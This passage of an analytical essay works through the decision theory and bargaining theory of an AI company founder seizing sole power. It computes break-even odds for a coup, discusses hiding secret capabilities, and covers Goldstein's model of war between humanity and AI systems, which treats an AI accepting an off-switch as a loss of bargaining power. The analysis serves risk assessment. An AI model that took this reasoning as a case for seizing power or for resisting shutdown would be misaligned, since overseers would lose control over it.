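The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton defends a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Under this rule, Pascal can treat the chance that the mugger is telling the truth as zero and keep his wallet.

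For a would-be seizer, the rule only sets a minimum chance of success. A minimum of one in 10,000 raises the chance required for a prize of a million a hundredfold, but doesn't change the chance required for a prize of 10. The rule also wouldn't stop a founder who expects a 1% chance of success. A minimum high enough to stop that founder would be hard to defend in ordinary life, where we expect people to consider a 1% chance that an operation will cripple them.

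Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also make an attempt to seize power look safer than it is. A founder who ignores any probability below one in 10,000 may also ignore a one-in-20,000 chance that the attempt ends in human extinction.

Ignoring outcomes with small probabilities also makes the verdict depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. "Taking power" might have a 1% chance, but someone could divide it into a million detailed versions, each with its own date and cabinet, and each unlikely enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and setting aside a fixed amount of probability at each end, to be used only for breaking ties. The repaired rule no longer depends on how the outcomes are divided, but it gives strange results near the cut-off. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just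 above it of creating a single life. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility separates how much people value outcomes from how they feel about risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

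Buchak's method starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function R of the chance of doing at least that well. If R leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. For a risk-averse person, R makes the chance of a better outcome count for less. If Sheila squares her probabilities, the even chance of seeing 100 species counts as a quarter, so the second reserve is worth only 25 to her.

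For someone weighing a power seizure, the condition becomes

F + R(p)(W − F) > S

R(p) > (S − F) / (W − F)

The right-hand side is the old break-even probability. If R squares the probability, the new threshold is the square root of the old one, so a prize of 10 requires a chance of about 32%. A prize of a million requires 0.1%, which is a thousand times higher than before but still very low. To raise that threshold to 10%, the person would have to take the sixth power of the probability. They would then value a 50% chance of winning 100 at less than 2, and hardly anyone who founds a company is that cautious. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that risk weighting does not prevent recklessness unless utility also has a ceiling, because R(p) stays fixed while W can grow without limit.

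Risk weighting makes much more difference when the worst outcome is as bad as the best is good. Pettigrew applies it to four possible futures. A long and happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a one-in-100,000 chance. A long and miserable one, in which people may be slaves to a small oligarchy, is worth −10¹⁹ and is a hundred times less likely. The other two, a mediocre future and early extinction, fall between these in value. Ordinary expected utility favours a charity that reduces the risk of extinction. But if the weighting function R raises probabilities to a power greater than 1.5, the best choice is a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. At a power of 1.5, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one.

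This is only a moderate dislike of risk. In Sheila's case, it would mean preferring 35 species for sure to an even chance of 100 or none. Pettigrew leaves open whether we should accept his alarming conclusion or reject one of the assumptions that led to it.

The effect on a power seizure is just as large. Suppose again that the prize is worth a million and the attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing an equally large disaster. Under ordinary expected utility, the chance of success must be slightly above 0.1%, but if the person squares probabilities, it must be about 4.5%. This matters mainly to people who care about everyone else, since a selfish seizer can only suffer so much.

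### Seizing power for the good of the world

Nothing so far requires the seizer to be right about what is good. A selfish founder who wants the universe as a monument to himself can put a huge value on W without claiming that anyone else should. People whose own desires are easily satisfied can value W just as highly for moral reasons, if they think every additional happy life matters as much as the last.

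Longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future often matter most, already make calculations of this kind. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. This gives an expected future population of at least 100 trillion, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in two million is worth 50 million lives. The paper argues for measures such as asteroid defences and pandemic research, but someone who wanted to seize power could use the same arithmetic to justify a coup.

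This borrowed argument also needs the premise that the seizer's rule would be better than whatever would happen otherwise. For an altruist, S changes from the comfort of an executive's life to the expected value of humanity's future if nobody seizes power, which is also astronomical. F is the value of the future after a failed coup. Unlike in the selfish version, multiplying the number of reachable stars by a thousand leaves the break-even probability unchanged, because it multiplies S, W and F by a thousand.

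S is again 1, but it now stands for the value of the whole future under ordinary politics. If the altruist's rule would be 20% better and a failed attempt would make the future 5% worse, the break-even probability is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. If the altruist's rule would be even slightly worse than the alternative, no chance of success is high enough to justify an attempt. The dangerous case is someone who thinks a failed coup wouldn't harm the world and doesn't mind going to prison. For that person, the break-even probability is zero, so believing they would govern slightly better than everyone else is enough to justify an attempt at any odds.

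Such a belief is hard to justify. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a lasting dictatorship could be anything from the best possible future to the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart. Even a sincere dictator might be mistaken about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxies with temples to the wrong god. Suppose an altruist sees a 60% chance of ruling twice as well as the world would have managed and a 40% chance of producing a worthless future. Then W is 1.2, and an attempt might be justified. If the bad outcome is instead as bad as the ordinary future is good, W falls to 0.8, and an attempt can't be justified.

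Preventing extinction would not always give an altruist enough reason to centralize control. In an example from MacAskill and Assadi, governments can eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian control would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither problem is worth 1, forming the government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

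The answer also depends on whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew describes eight mountaineers roped together below a dangerous stretch. They all want to reach the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three think the gamble is not worth taking. The weather is changing, so the leader has to decide before she can consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. A founder who wants to seize power for humanity's benefit is in a similar position, but would be exposing billions of people to the risk and usually has plenty of time to ask them.

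## How much better is sole control than a share?

In most of the examples so far, an executive who tried to seize power risked the life they already had for a chance at the whole future. But transformative AI could make almost everyone far richer, including executives who never try to seize power. If the world divides the new wealth at all widely, S, the value of not trying, includes a share of the long-term future. An executive who tries then risks that share for a chance at the whole, and how attractive that is depends on what they want resources for.

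A small share of the future would nearly satisfy someone with satiable preferences, such as a wish for comfort and a long life. For someone with insatiable preferences, such as a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, each further unit of resources is worth about as much as the last.

Suppose the future holds 10³⁰ units of resources, an equal share among ten billion people is 10²⁰ units, and a failed attempt leaves the seizer with one unit. If value is linear, so that doubling the resources doubles the value, the break-even probability is

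(10²⁰ − 1) / (10³⁰ − 1) ≈ 1 in 10¹⁰

If value is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. One unit is then worth 0, the equal share 20 and the whole future 30, so the break-even probability is

(20 − 0) / (30 − 0) ≈ 67%

| How value grows with resources | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| In proportion (linear) | 1 in 10 billion |
| With the square root | 1 in 100,000 |
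| With the tenth root | about 10% |
| With the logarithm | about 67% |
| Not at all above 10¹⁵ units | 100% |

Someone with logarithmic utility would always like more, and their utility has no upper limit. But an equal share already provides twenty of the thirty possible tenfold increases, and sole control adds only the last ten.

When S was fixed, a bigger prize always lowered the break-even probability, but here the share grows along with the prize. If the future held a million times more, the linear threshold would stay at one in ten billion and the logarithmic one would rise to 26/36, or about 72%. But moving from linear to logarithmic value raises the threshold nearly seven-billion-fold. In this comparison, the threshold depends almost entirely on the shape of the person's preferences and hardly at all on the number of reachable stars.

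Diminishing returns alone don't rule out the gamble. Someone whose value grows with the square root of their resources needs four times as much to be twice as well off, but would still gamble on a 1 in 50,000 chance of sole control.

The 67% threshold also depends on what a failed seizer has left. If they kept 10¹⁰ units, perhaps after a pardon, the logarithmic threshold would be only 50%. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone with these preferences would never accept any risk of ending up with nothing. People do accept small risks of death, so the logarithm is a poor guide to how they weigh it. The founder of a successful AI company might expect much more than an equal share. If that share were 1% of the future, the founder's break-even probability would be 1% if value is linear and 93% if it is logarithmic.

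### Drexler's case for sharing

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues for cooperation by treating value as the logarithm of resources. A "Paretotopian" outcome leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost nobody worse off. Drexler imagines two parties dividing the world's resources, and compares a modest increase in the total with a thousandfold one.

Suppose two parties start with half each, and one of them tries to take 90% of the enlarged total, falling back to its starting position if it fails. If the total has grown by half, taking 90% gains it about two and a half times as much as an even split, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the grab is worthwhile at any chance of success above 41%. If the total has grown a thousandfold, taking 90% gains it only about 9% more than an even split, and the grab needs a 92% chance. The extra benefit of being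 greedy is the same in both cases, but abundance increases what the greedy party stands to lose. Drexler adds that a fight could destroy much of what the two are fighting over.

He doubts that a logarithm describes how people value such gains. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in yearly income from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth the same as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first. If so, extra income loses value to them even faster than a logarithm implies, and the case for sharing is stronger. This argument applies only to someone who decides once, in advance, from roughly their current position. A leader who has already become a thousand times richer may have got used to it and may care about doubling again.

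Drexler acknowledges two desires that growth satisfies less easily. One is the desire for status, because making everyone richer leaves their ranking unchanged. He thinks abundance still helps somewhat, because the richest could stay far ahead while everyone else lived very well. The other is the desire for power over other people, which he says "remains problematic" and connects with the fear that a stronger party will use its strength. He believes unequal parties can still make themselves secure, but he leaves that argument to other work.

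Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the United States and China, supposing that each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both countries value resources logarithmically, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Both would accept that split as long as each country's chance of winning was between about 8% and 92%. A country with linear preferences would value the even gamble at about 5,000 units, so it would gain almost nothing from the deal. If it had a 60% chance of winning, it would refuse the split even if each side could trust the other to keep the agreement.

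### Trading with people who want something else

Someone with linear preferences might still do well by sharing control if most other people's preferences are satiable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares this with a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can collect most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because he wants them more than their owners do.

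Groups might trade galaxies in the same way. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, people with ordinary ideas of a good life turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while a smaller group that wants to maximize total happiness takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best it could imagine.

In the worked example, suppose one person in a million is insatiable and everyone else will trade nearly all of their distant resources for something they want closer to home. Ten thousand people then divide almost the whole future and get about 10²⁶ units each. For a founder among them, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000. Trade has made the founder's share a million times more valuable, but a 1% chance of sole control still has a higher expected value.

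The gains mostly disappear when both sides are insatiable and care about the distant future. They could look for a hybrid good that serves both, such as a society blissful enough for people who value only pleasure and wise enough for people who value only wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would achieve much once each side knows which use of a galaxy it likes best, because the two best uses will probably be very different. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each of two equal partners gets.

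Similar values can make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, no temple serves them both. Either could strike a better bargain with Claudia, who cares about the environment. A founder whose vision closely resembles a rival's may therefore gain less from a compromise than the resemblance suggests.

Threats are another weakness. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even a small number of carried-out threats could cancel much of the benefit of trade. A founder who fears this has a moral-sounding reason to prefer sole control, since a sole ruler would have no rivals able to make such threats. But if the founder's values turned out to be mistaken, nobody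 with better values would have anything to bargain with.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Insatiable people can do much better by working together if they share at least one aim. A moral public good is something, such as an end to factory farming, that many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. In the main example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people own a galaxy each. They can each fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a flourishing one, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations.

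If a flourishing galaxy is worth 1 to each person, an owner acting alone gets 1,000 by choosing simulations. If all the owners choose flourishing civilisations, each gets a million galaxies worth 1 apiece, a thousand times as much. Cooperating benefits them this much even though their preferences are entirely linear.

People who cooperate on a shared aim each do better than by owning one galaxy and pursuing a separate aim, but worse than by owning everything alone. A dictator could fill all million galaxies with simulations of himself, which he would value at a billion. If failure is worth 0, cooperation raises the break-even probability of successfully seizing power from one in a million to one in a thousand. If everybody cooperates and a person values the private aim N times as much as the shared one, the threshold is 1/N. Forethought finds an N of a few thousand or a few million quite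 plausible, which would put the threshold between one in a few thousand and one in a few million. The argument removes the reason to seize power only for someone whose strongest aim is the shared one.

If control is shared, the owners also need a way to cooperate. Each would most like to keep simulating themselves while the others build civilisations. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses, and one that needs only 90% of them to sign tempts each person to leave the signing to others. Forethought's preferred solution is a government that many people control and that can tax them to pay for what they vote for.

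Without such a government, dividing power may make things worse. In an appendix, Forethought works through cases in which both private and shared goods have diminishing returns. Spending on the shared good is lowest when many people hold power and can't coordinate, higher under a dictator, and highest when many people coordinate. A dictator spends more on it than an uncoordinated population because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than ten billion people's. A founder who thinks humanity will never coordinate could take this as a reason to rule alone, but it is a good reason only if the founder really does care about the shared good, which everyone else would have to take on trust.

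### Which human aims are insatiable?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Participants chose a prize in an imaginary lottery, with options rising in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. The chance of winning was the same for every prize. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Depending on the country, between 8% and 39% chose the maximum.

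Someone who turns down a free $100 billion has preferences about money that flatten more sharply than a logarithm. But the people who took the top prize need not be insatiable in the sense that matters here, because anyone who wants even slightly more money should take it, including someone with logarithmic preferences. The 8% to 39% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of people who are insatiable in that sense. The choice was also hypothetical and concerned money for one's own life, so it may be weak evidence of how people value control over everyone's future.

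*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) reports that the minority with unlimited wants put more weight on power, success and independence. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although helping others ranked no higher among their values than among other people's. It seems reasonable to guess that founders of very large companies come disproportionately from this minority, but the survey did not test that.

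Power may be worth having for its own sake. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, had participants divide money between two strangers to find two divisions that each participant liked equally. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between the two instead of leaving the choice to somebody else. Which division was chosen didn't affect the participant's earnings, and nobody was watching, so a willingness to pay showed that the participant valued deciding for its own sake.

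Of 1,514 people in six countries, 41.4% would pay to keep the decision, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to give it up. Those who would pay gave up 8.2% of their endowment on average. People with a stronger preference for power also tended to care less about equality and to view rule by strong leaders or the army more favourably. Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for power* (2020) found earlier that a substantial fraction of people accept lower payoffs in exchange for power over others.

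So a liking for power is common, and it is associated with attitudes that would make a dictatorship more acceptable. But deciding for two strangers involves very little power, and neither experiment shows whether ruling ten billion people is worth much more than ruling ten thousand. If the value of power levels off quickly as the number of people ruled grows, running a large company may provide most of it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz also distinguish wanting to influence others from wanting autonomy, and a secure share of the future would probably satisfy someone who only wanted to be free of other people's orders.

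The wish to exclude others is harder to satisfy with a share. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) asked people the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the experiment. When the experimenter publicly barred randomly chosen participants from buying one, the others offered nearly 50% more. They valued having something that others wanted and could not get. In a separate auction, exclusion did not raise the bids of people who knew that the excluded participants wanted the shirt less than they did.

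Almost everyone would like some say in the long-term future, so sole control would exclude a great many people from something they want. If excluding them made the whole future worth 50% more to the ruler, 45 instead of 30, the logarithmic break-even probability would fall from 67% to 44%. The linear one would only fall from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 15 billion. What holds for T-shirts may not hold for galaxies, but the calculation shows that fairly ordinary possessiveness could matter a good deal to someone with otherwise modest wants.

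Rank is a different problem, because only one person can be first, however many resources there are. A founder who is already first and expects to stay there has little to gain from seizing power, but one who is about to lose that place has much more to gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rivalry can also become open-ended. If two rivals each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other has, each one's wants grow with the other's resources. A desire to dominate is even harder to satisfy through bargaining, because what the ruler wants is other people's subjection, and they may not agree to that whatever they are offered.

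How much better sole control is than a share depends on the ideology. A small planet might satisfy believers who want to live by their own rules among people who agree with them. Believers who want everyone to live by those rules would get almost nothing from an equal share, and more empty galaxies would not help. For utilitarians, value usually rises more nearly in proportion to resources, unless they accept a ceiling on moral value. But a utilitarian doesn't mind who creates the happiness, so has no need to rule if others will create it too.

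A utilitarian who doubts that people's values will converge might conclude that they should gain as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. They think such a person would usually do more good by assuming that values can converge and, for example, working to reduce extinction risk. They make an exception for anyone who could multiply their own power enormously, and the head of a leading AI company could easily believe that it applies to them.

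### When selfish wants run out

A small share would satisfy most selfish wants, but even a selfish founder may not be safe, because very few people want only one kind of thing. As people become richer, the wants that level off soonest stop mattering, and they spend more and more on whichever want levels off most slowly. On this argument, a person with even a slight wish to improve the world would eventually spend almost everything on improving it.

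MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that most of the future's resources will go toward the wants with the most slowly diminishing returns, but they don't assume that those wants will be good. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or collect galaxies like stamps, or want ever more shrines to himself. They also see little sign that great wealth makes people generous. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield.

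A desire too weak to notice today can still determine whether someone tries to seize power. Suppose a founder has logarithmic preferences about their own life but would also like to spread their philosophy among the stars. They value 10²⁵ units spent on the philosophy as much as a tenfold increase in personal resources. With an equal share of 10²⁰ units, they would spend nothing on the philosophy, because personal uses would bring a higher return. With all 10³⁰ units, they would keep less than 0.001% for themselves and spend the rest on the philosophy, for a total value of about 100,000. The equal share is still worth 20, so the desire lowers the break-even probability from 67% to about 0.02%. Nobody could detect this desire from the founder's current spending, and the founder might not know how strong it is.

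People who would rather share have a reason to settle the shares early. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a bargain made while people still lack ordinary goods can give many of them most of what they want, but once those people are very rich, they may care mainly about things they can never get enough of.

Not everyone's spending shifts in this way. According to Forethought, people today behave roughly as if they set aside a fixed fraction of their resources for moral causes, whatever those resources could achieve. But this doesn't show how willing they are to gamble. Two founders could each give away 6% of their wealth however rich they were, even if the first valued a doubled fortune twice as much and the second gained the same fixed amount of value from every doubling. In the worked example, the first would attempt a seizure with a one in ten billion chance of success, while the second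 would want a chance better than two in three.

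## Why fight when a deal would leave everyone better off?

A founder who would never settle for an equal share could still bargain instead of fighting for everything, because a government or rival company that might lose the fight would give something up to avoid it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when they could bargain in the same way. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet wars keep happening.

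He complained that most explanations showed why a war might look attractive without showing why no deal looked better. The break-even calculations for a power seizure have the same gap, because they compare an attempt with staying put rather than with the best deal the leader could get.

### The bargaining range

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the head of an AI company would win a fight against the government with probability 0.3. Fighting would cost each side 0.1. The leader can then expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight, and the government can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Both would do better with any deal that gives the leader more than 0.2 and leaves the government more than 0.6, so the leader's share can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The width of this bargaining range always equals the sum of the two sides' costs.

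Fearon's proof that such a range exists assumes that both sides recognise there is one true probability of victory, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize as finely as they want. Dislike of risk widens the range. A leader whose utility grows with the square root of their share would accept a certain 9% of the prize in place of a 30% chance of all of it, even if the fighting itself caused no losses.

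Costs in this model are measured relative to the value of the prize, so for a founder who thinks prison is trivial compared with control of the galaxies, the personal cost of fighting is close to zero. If each side's cost is only 0.01, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to between 0.29 and 0.31. A deal is still possible, but a small mistake about the odds of winning can prevent one.

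By contrast, damage to the prize itself grows with the prize. If a fight had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and did no other harm, the leader could expect 0.27 of the prize from fighting and the government 0.63. Both would do better with a deal that gave the leader between 0.27 and 0.37, however many stars were at stake.

### Secret capabilities

Suppose the leader has a system that nobody outside the company has seen, and privately puts the chance of winning at 0.6. The government still thinks the chance is 0.3. The leader now wants a share of at least 0.5 and the government will concede at most 0.4, so they cannot agree. In this example, any such disagreement larger than 0.2, the total the two sides would lose by fighting, prevents a deal.

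Disagreement about who would win doesn't fully explain war, since two rational sides could compare their evidence and settle. Fearon argues that they often can't, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and may also have a reason to hide it. In February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. The Russians were almost certain they would win, so they refused to make real concessions. Japan could not correct them, because they would have dismissed a bare claim about its chances, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

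A company head with a secret system is in a similar position. A boast proves nothing, because someone with an ordinary system would make the same boast. If the company head demonstrates the system, the government might decide to confiscate it. Outsiders can learn the size of a data centre from satellite photographs, but not what its computers are running.

A government that can't tell how strong the leader is may rationally choose to risk a fight. Suppose it thinks the leader's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. A weak leader would settle for almost nothing and a strong one for 0.4. Offering 0.4 avoids a fight and leaves the government with 0.6. Offering almost nothing leaves it with nearly 1 if the leader is weak and 0.4 if the leader is strong and fights, for an average of about 0.7. The government does better with the low offer, even though it expects a fight half the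 time.

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have their own goals and roughly human-level power. He expects disagreement about the odds to be unusually common in such a conflict because a score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war, AI systems can behave unpredictably in new settings, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Most of this applies equally to a human leader who relies on AI to win. The leader may not know how well the system would perform either, so an honest mistake about the odds is as plausible as a bluff.

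Inspections could reduce the disagreement, but they can also expose secrets. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the researchers Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off a primary reason arms control treaties fail. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that people cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. An AI inspector might do better, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that an AI, unlike a person, could bind itself to erase whatever private information it received. A company might let such an inspector examine its systems and report only whether they crossed an agreed threshold.

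Better evidence can still leave one side worse off. In a game from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a defender may be strong or weak, and an AI can publicly prove that a strong defender is strong. An attacker who receives no proof concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than if the AI did not exist. A government with poor defences might therefore prefer that no government could prove how good its defences were.

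Learning what the other side really wants can also reveal that no acceptable deal exists. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it came to believe that it could not satisfy him with concessions it was willing to make. A government that discovered how much a founder really wanted might react the same way.

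None of this makes a fight certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Promises that the stronger side will break

Now suppose there are no secrets, but both sides know that the leader's advantage is temporary. Once the government has comparable AI, the leader's chance of winning will fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The government could then get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so the most it will let the leader keep is 0.15. By fighting now, the leader can expect 0.2. Both would be better off if the government promised the leader 0.3 and kept the promise, but the leader knows the government will break it once it has comparable AI.

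Even 0.15 is generous, because by that time a fight would have negative expected value for the leader, so a government that bargained hard could offer almost nothing.

| Leader's later chance of winning | Most the government would honour | Enough to prevent a fight now? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Only just |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | No |

The deal fails when the leader's chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the chance falls by 0.25 and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side lost only 0.01 by fighting, a fall of just over two percentage points would be enough. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts of power cause this failure in several seemingly different models, including models of preventive wars, civil wars and coups. The model doesn't require either side to be a state.

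A leader whose power is growing creates the opposite problem. If the leader's chance were about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the government could expect 0.6 from acting now, but later the leader would leave it no more than 0.4. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. A company head whose power is growing may therefore have good reason to slow down or to share the sources of the company's strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for the same reason.

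Goldstein expects such shifts between AI systems and humanity, because AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve itself. Some bargains that both sides would want could also change the balance of power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker, and so less able to enforce whatever it was promised in return. A founder who agreed to let the government shut down the company's computers would have the same problem.

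The problem is just as serious between states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that is about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Its rivals might accept this if they could trust its promise to leave them alone. If they can't, they may prefer a preventive attack, even at the risk of nuclear war. A penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed everything the United States could gain by breaking it, and a sum that looks huge today might be trivial after AI had transformed the economy. The people in charge may also change, or may want more once domination becomes easy. Likewise, a founder who sincerely pledges to share may be replaced or come to want more.

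Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the future is uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it. The same doubts can make a deal possible in the worked example. If the leader thinks there is an even chance that the odds will stay at 0.3, the leader can expect the government to honour at most 0.275, the average of 0.4 and 0.15, which is more than the 0.2 from fighting now.

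### Payment in advance

The government could make up the shortfall by giving the other side more before the balance of power shifts. In Powell's model, the most the rising side can credibly offer is everything available today plus whatever it will still honour later. Suppose a fraction s of the prize's value is available now, and each side would lose a tenth of what remained if they fought later. The best credible offer is then s + 0.15(1 − s), which reaches 0.2 when s is about 6%.

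In most disputes, 6% is a small amount to ask for, but to a leader who values every star system equally, the whole present-day economy is a negligible fraction of the prize. An impatient leader, or one whose preferences can be satisfied, might value money, safety and honours today at far more than 6% of the total. Payment in advance therefore works best on the leaders who have the least reason to gamble on seizing everything.

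Gradual change is usually safer than sudden change because the sides can compensate each other along the way. But being gradual also helps less when nearly everything of value comes later. If the leader's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year for five years, and almost nothing changed hands in the meantime, the leader would still get at most 0.15 and would do better by fighting at the start.

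The government could hand over lasting power instead of goods, such as a protected role in running the most advanced systems. If this kept the leader's later chance of winning above 0.1, the government would have to keep honouring a share of more than 0.2. But the leader might use the new power to demand more. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more concessions. Finland and the Soviet Union then fought a war that both clearly wanted to avoid.

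Smaller concessions leave more room for agreement. In one version of Powell's model, where fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a fight is certain only if a single concession raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. But small concessions may be hard to find if one AI system is decisive and the next best is useless.

### Can anyone divide control?

A founder who wanted control only for the sake of the resources could accept a guaranteed share of them instead of fighting. Someone who wants rank or domination has nothing to split, because only one person can be sole ruler.

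Even when nobody can split the prize, both sides can do better than fighting. Powell proposes a lottery with the same odds as the war. The leader would get everything with probability 0.3 and the government with probability 0.7, so each would gain 0.1 by avoiding the losses from fighting. This works even for people who enjoy risk, because they get the same gamble without those losses. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided expensive wars between families.

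The lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, which is again a commitment problem. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Here the loser could still fight, because the government would still have its army and the leader would still have the AI.

No democratic government could stake control of its country on a lottery. Fearon's example of an indivisible issue is the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns, but this would have violated so many conventions that it was politically impossible. Sole control of a state is similarly indivisible, mainly because the public would refuse to treat it as something to trade.

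### When the challenger lives inside the state

The states in Fearon's argument have nobody above them to enforce their agreements. But if two company heads in the same country agree to share computing power or profits, a court can hold them to the contract, at least while the state remains stronger than both. A company head bargaining with the government has no such protection, because the government is both the other party and the enforcer. Independent courts and a constitution help, but only as long as those in power obey them.

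A state can also threaten war openly during negotiations, but a citizen who announced a 30% chance of overthrowing the government would probably be arrested. Plotters therefore have to hide the strength that might have won them a concession. Company heads can bargain legally over taxes, contracts and regulation, but they can't openly threaten a coup to get better terms.

Governments have another reason to refuse a deal. Fearon notes that a state may choose a destructive war over a small concession so that others don't conclude it is easy to push around. A state that bought off one founder would invite threats from the next. It would also be rewarding the founder for obeying the law, which most citizens do without a reward.

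Most company heads today have no credible threat to bargain with. If their chance of winning is 0.05 and they would lose 0.1 by fighting, an attempt has negative expected value, so the government has no need to offer them anything. A government also loses much less by stopping one person early than by fighting a foreign army. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.3 but the government would lose only 0.01 by fighting, it will concede no more than 0.31.

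The leader's interests may also differ from the company's. Powell describes a ruling faction that goes to war because peace would make it more likely to lose office, even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. Suppose a chief executive would enjoy 90% of whatever the company held if still in office, but only 10% if dismissed. A deal is worth 0.4 to the company but leaves the executive with a 20% chance of keeping the job, so it is worth about 0.10 to the executive. Fighting is worth 0.2 to the company and, if victory would make the executive's position secure, 0.18 to the executive. The executive would then prefer to fight, even though shareholders would do better with the deal.

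A conflict with a person should, in one respect, be easier to contain than a conflict with AIs. Goldstein worries that people and AIs would lack the shared reference points that help enemies limit a war, such as borders, cities and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. A founder and a government share all of these, as well as a constitution they can both use to judge when someone has overstepped. Goldstein also limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, because bargaining matters little to a side so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. For the same reason, the analysis doesn't extend to a founder with a decisive strategic advantage.

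### An AI that enforces the deal

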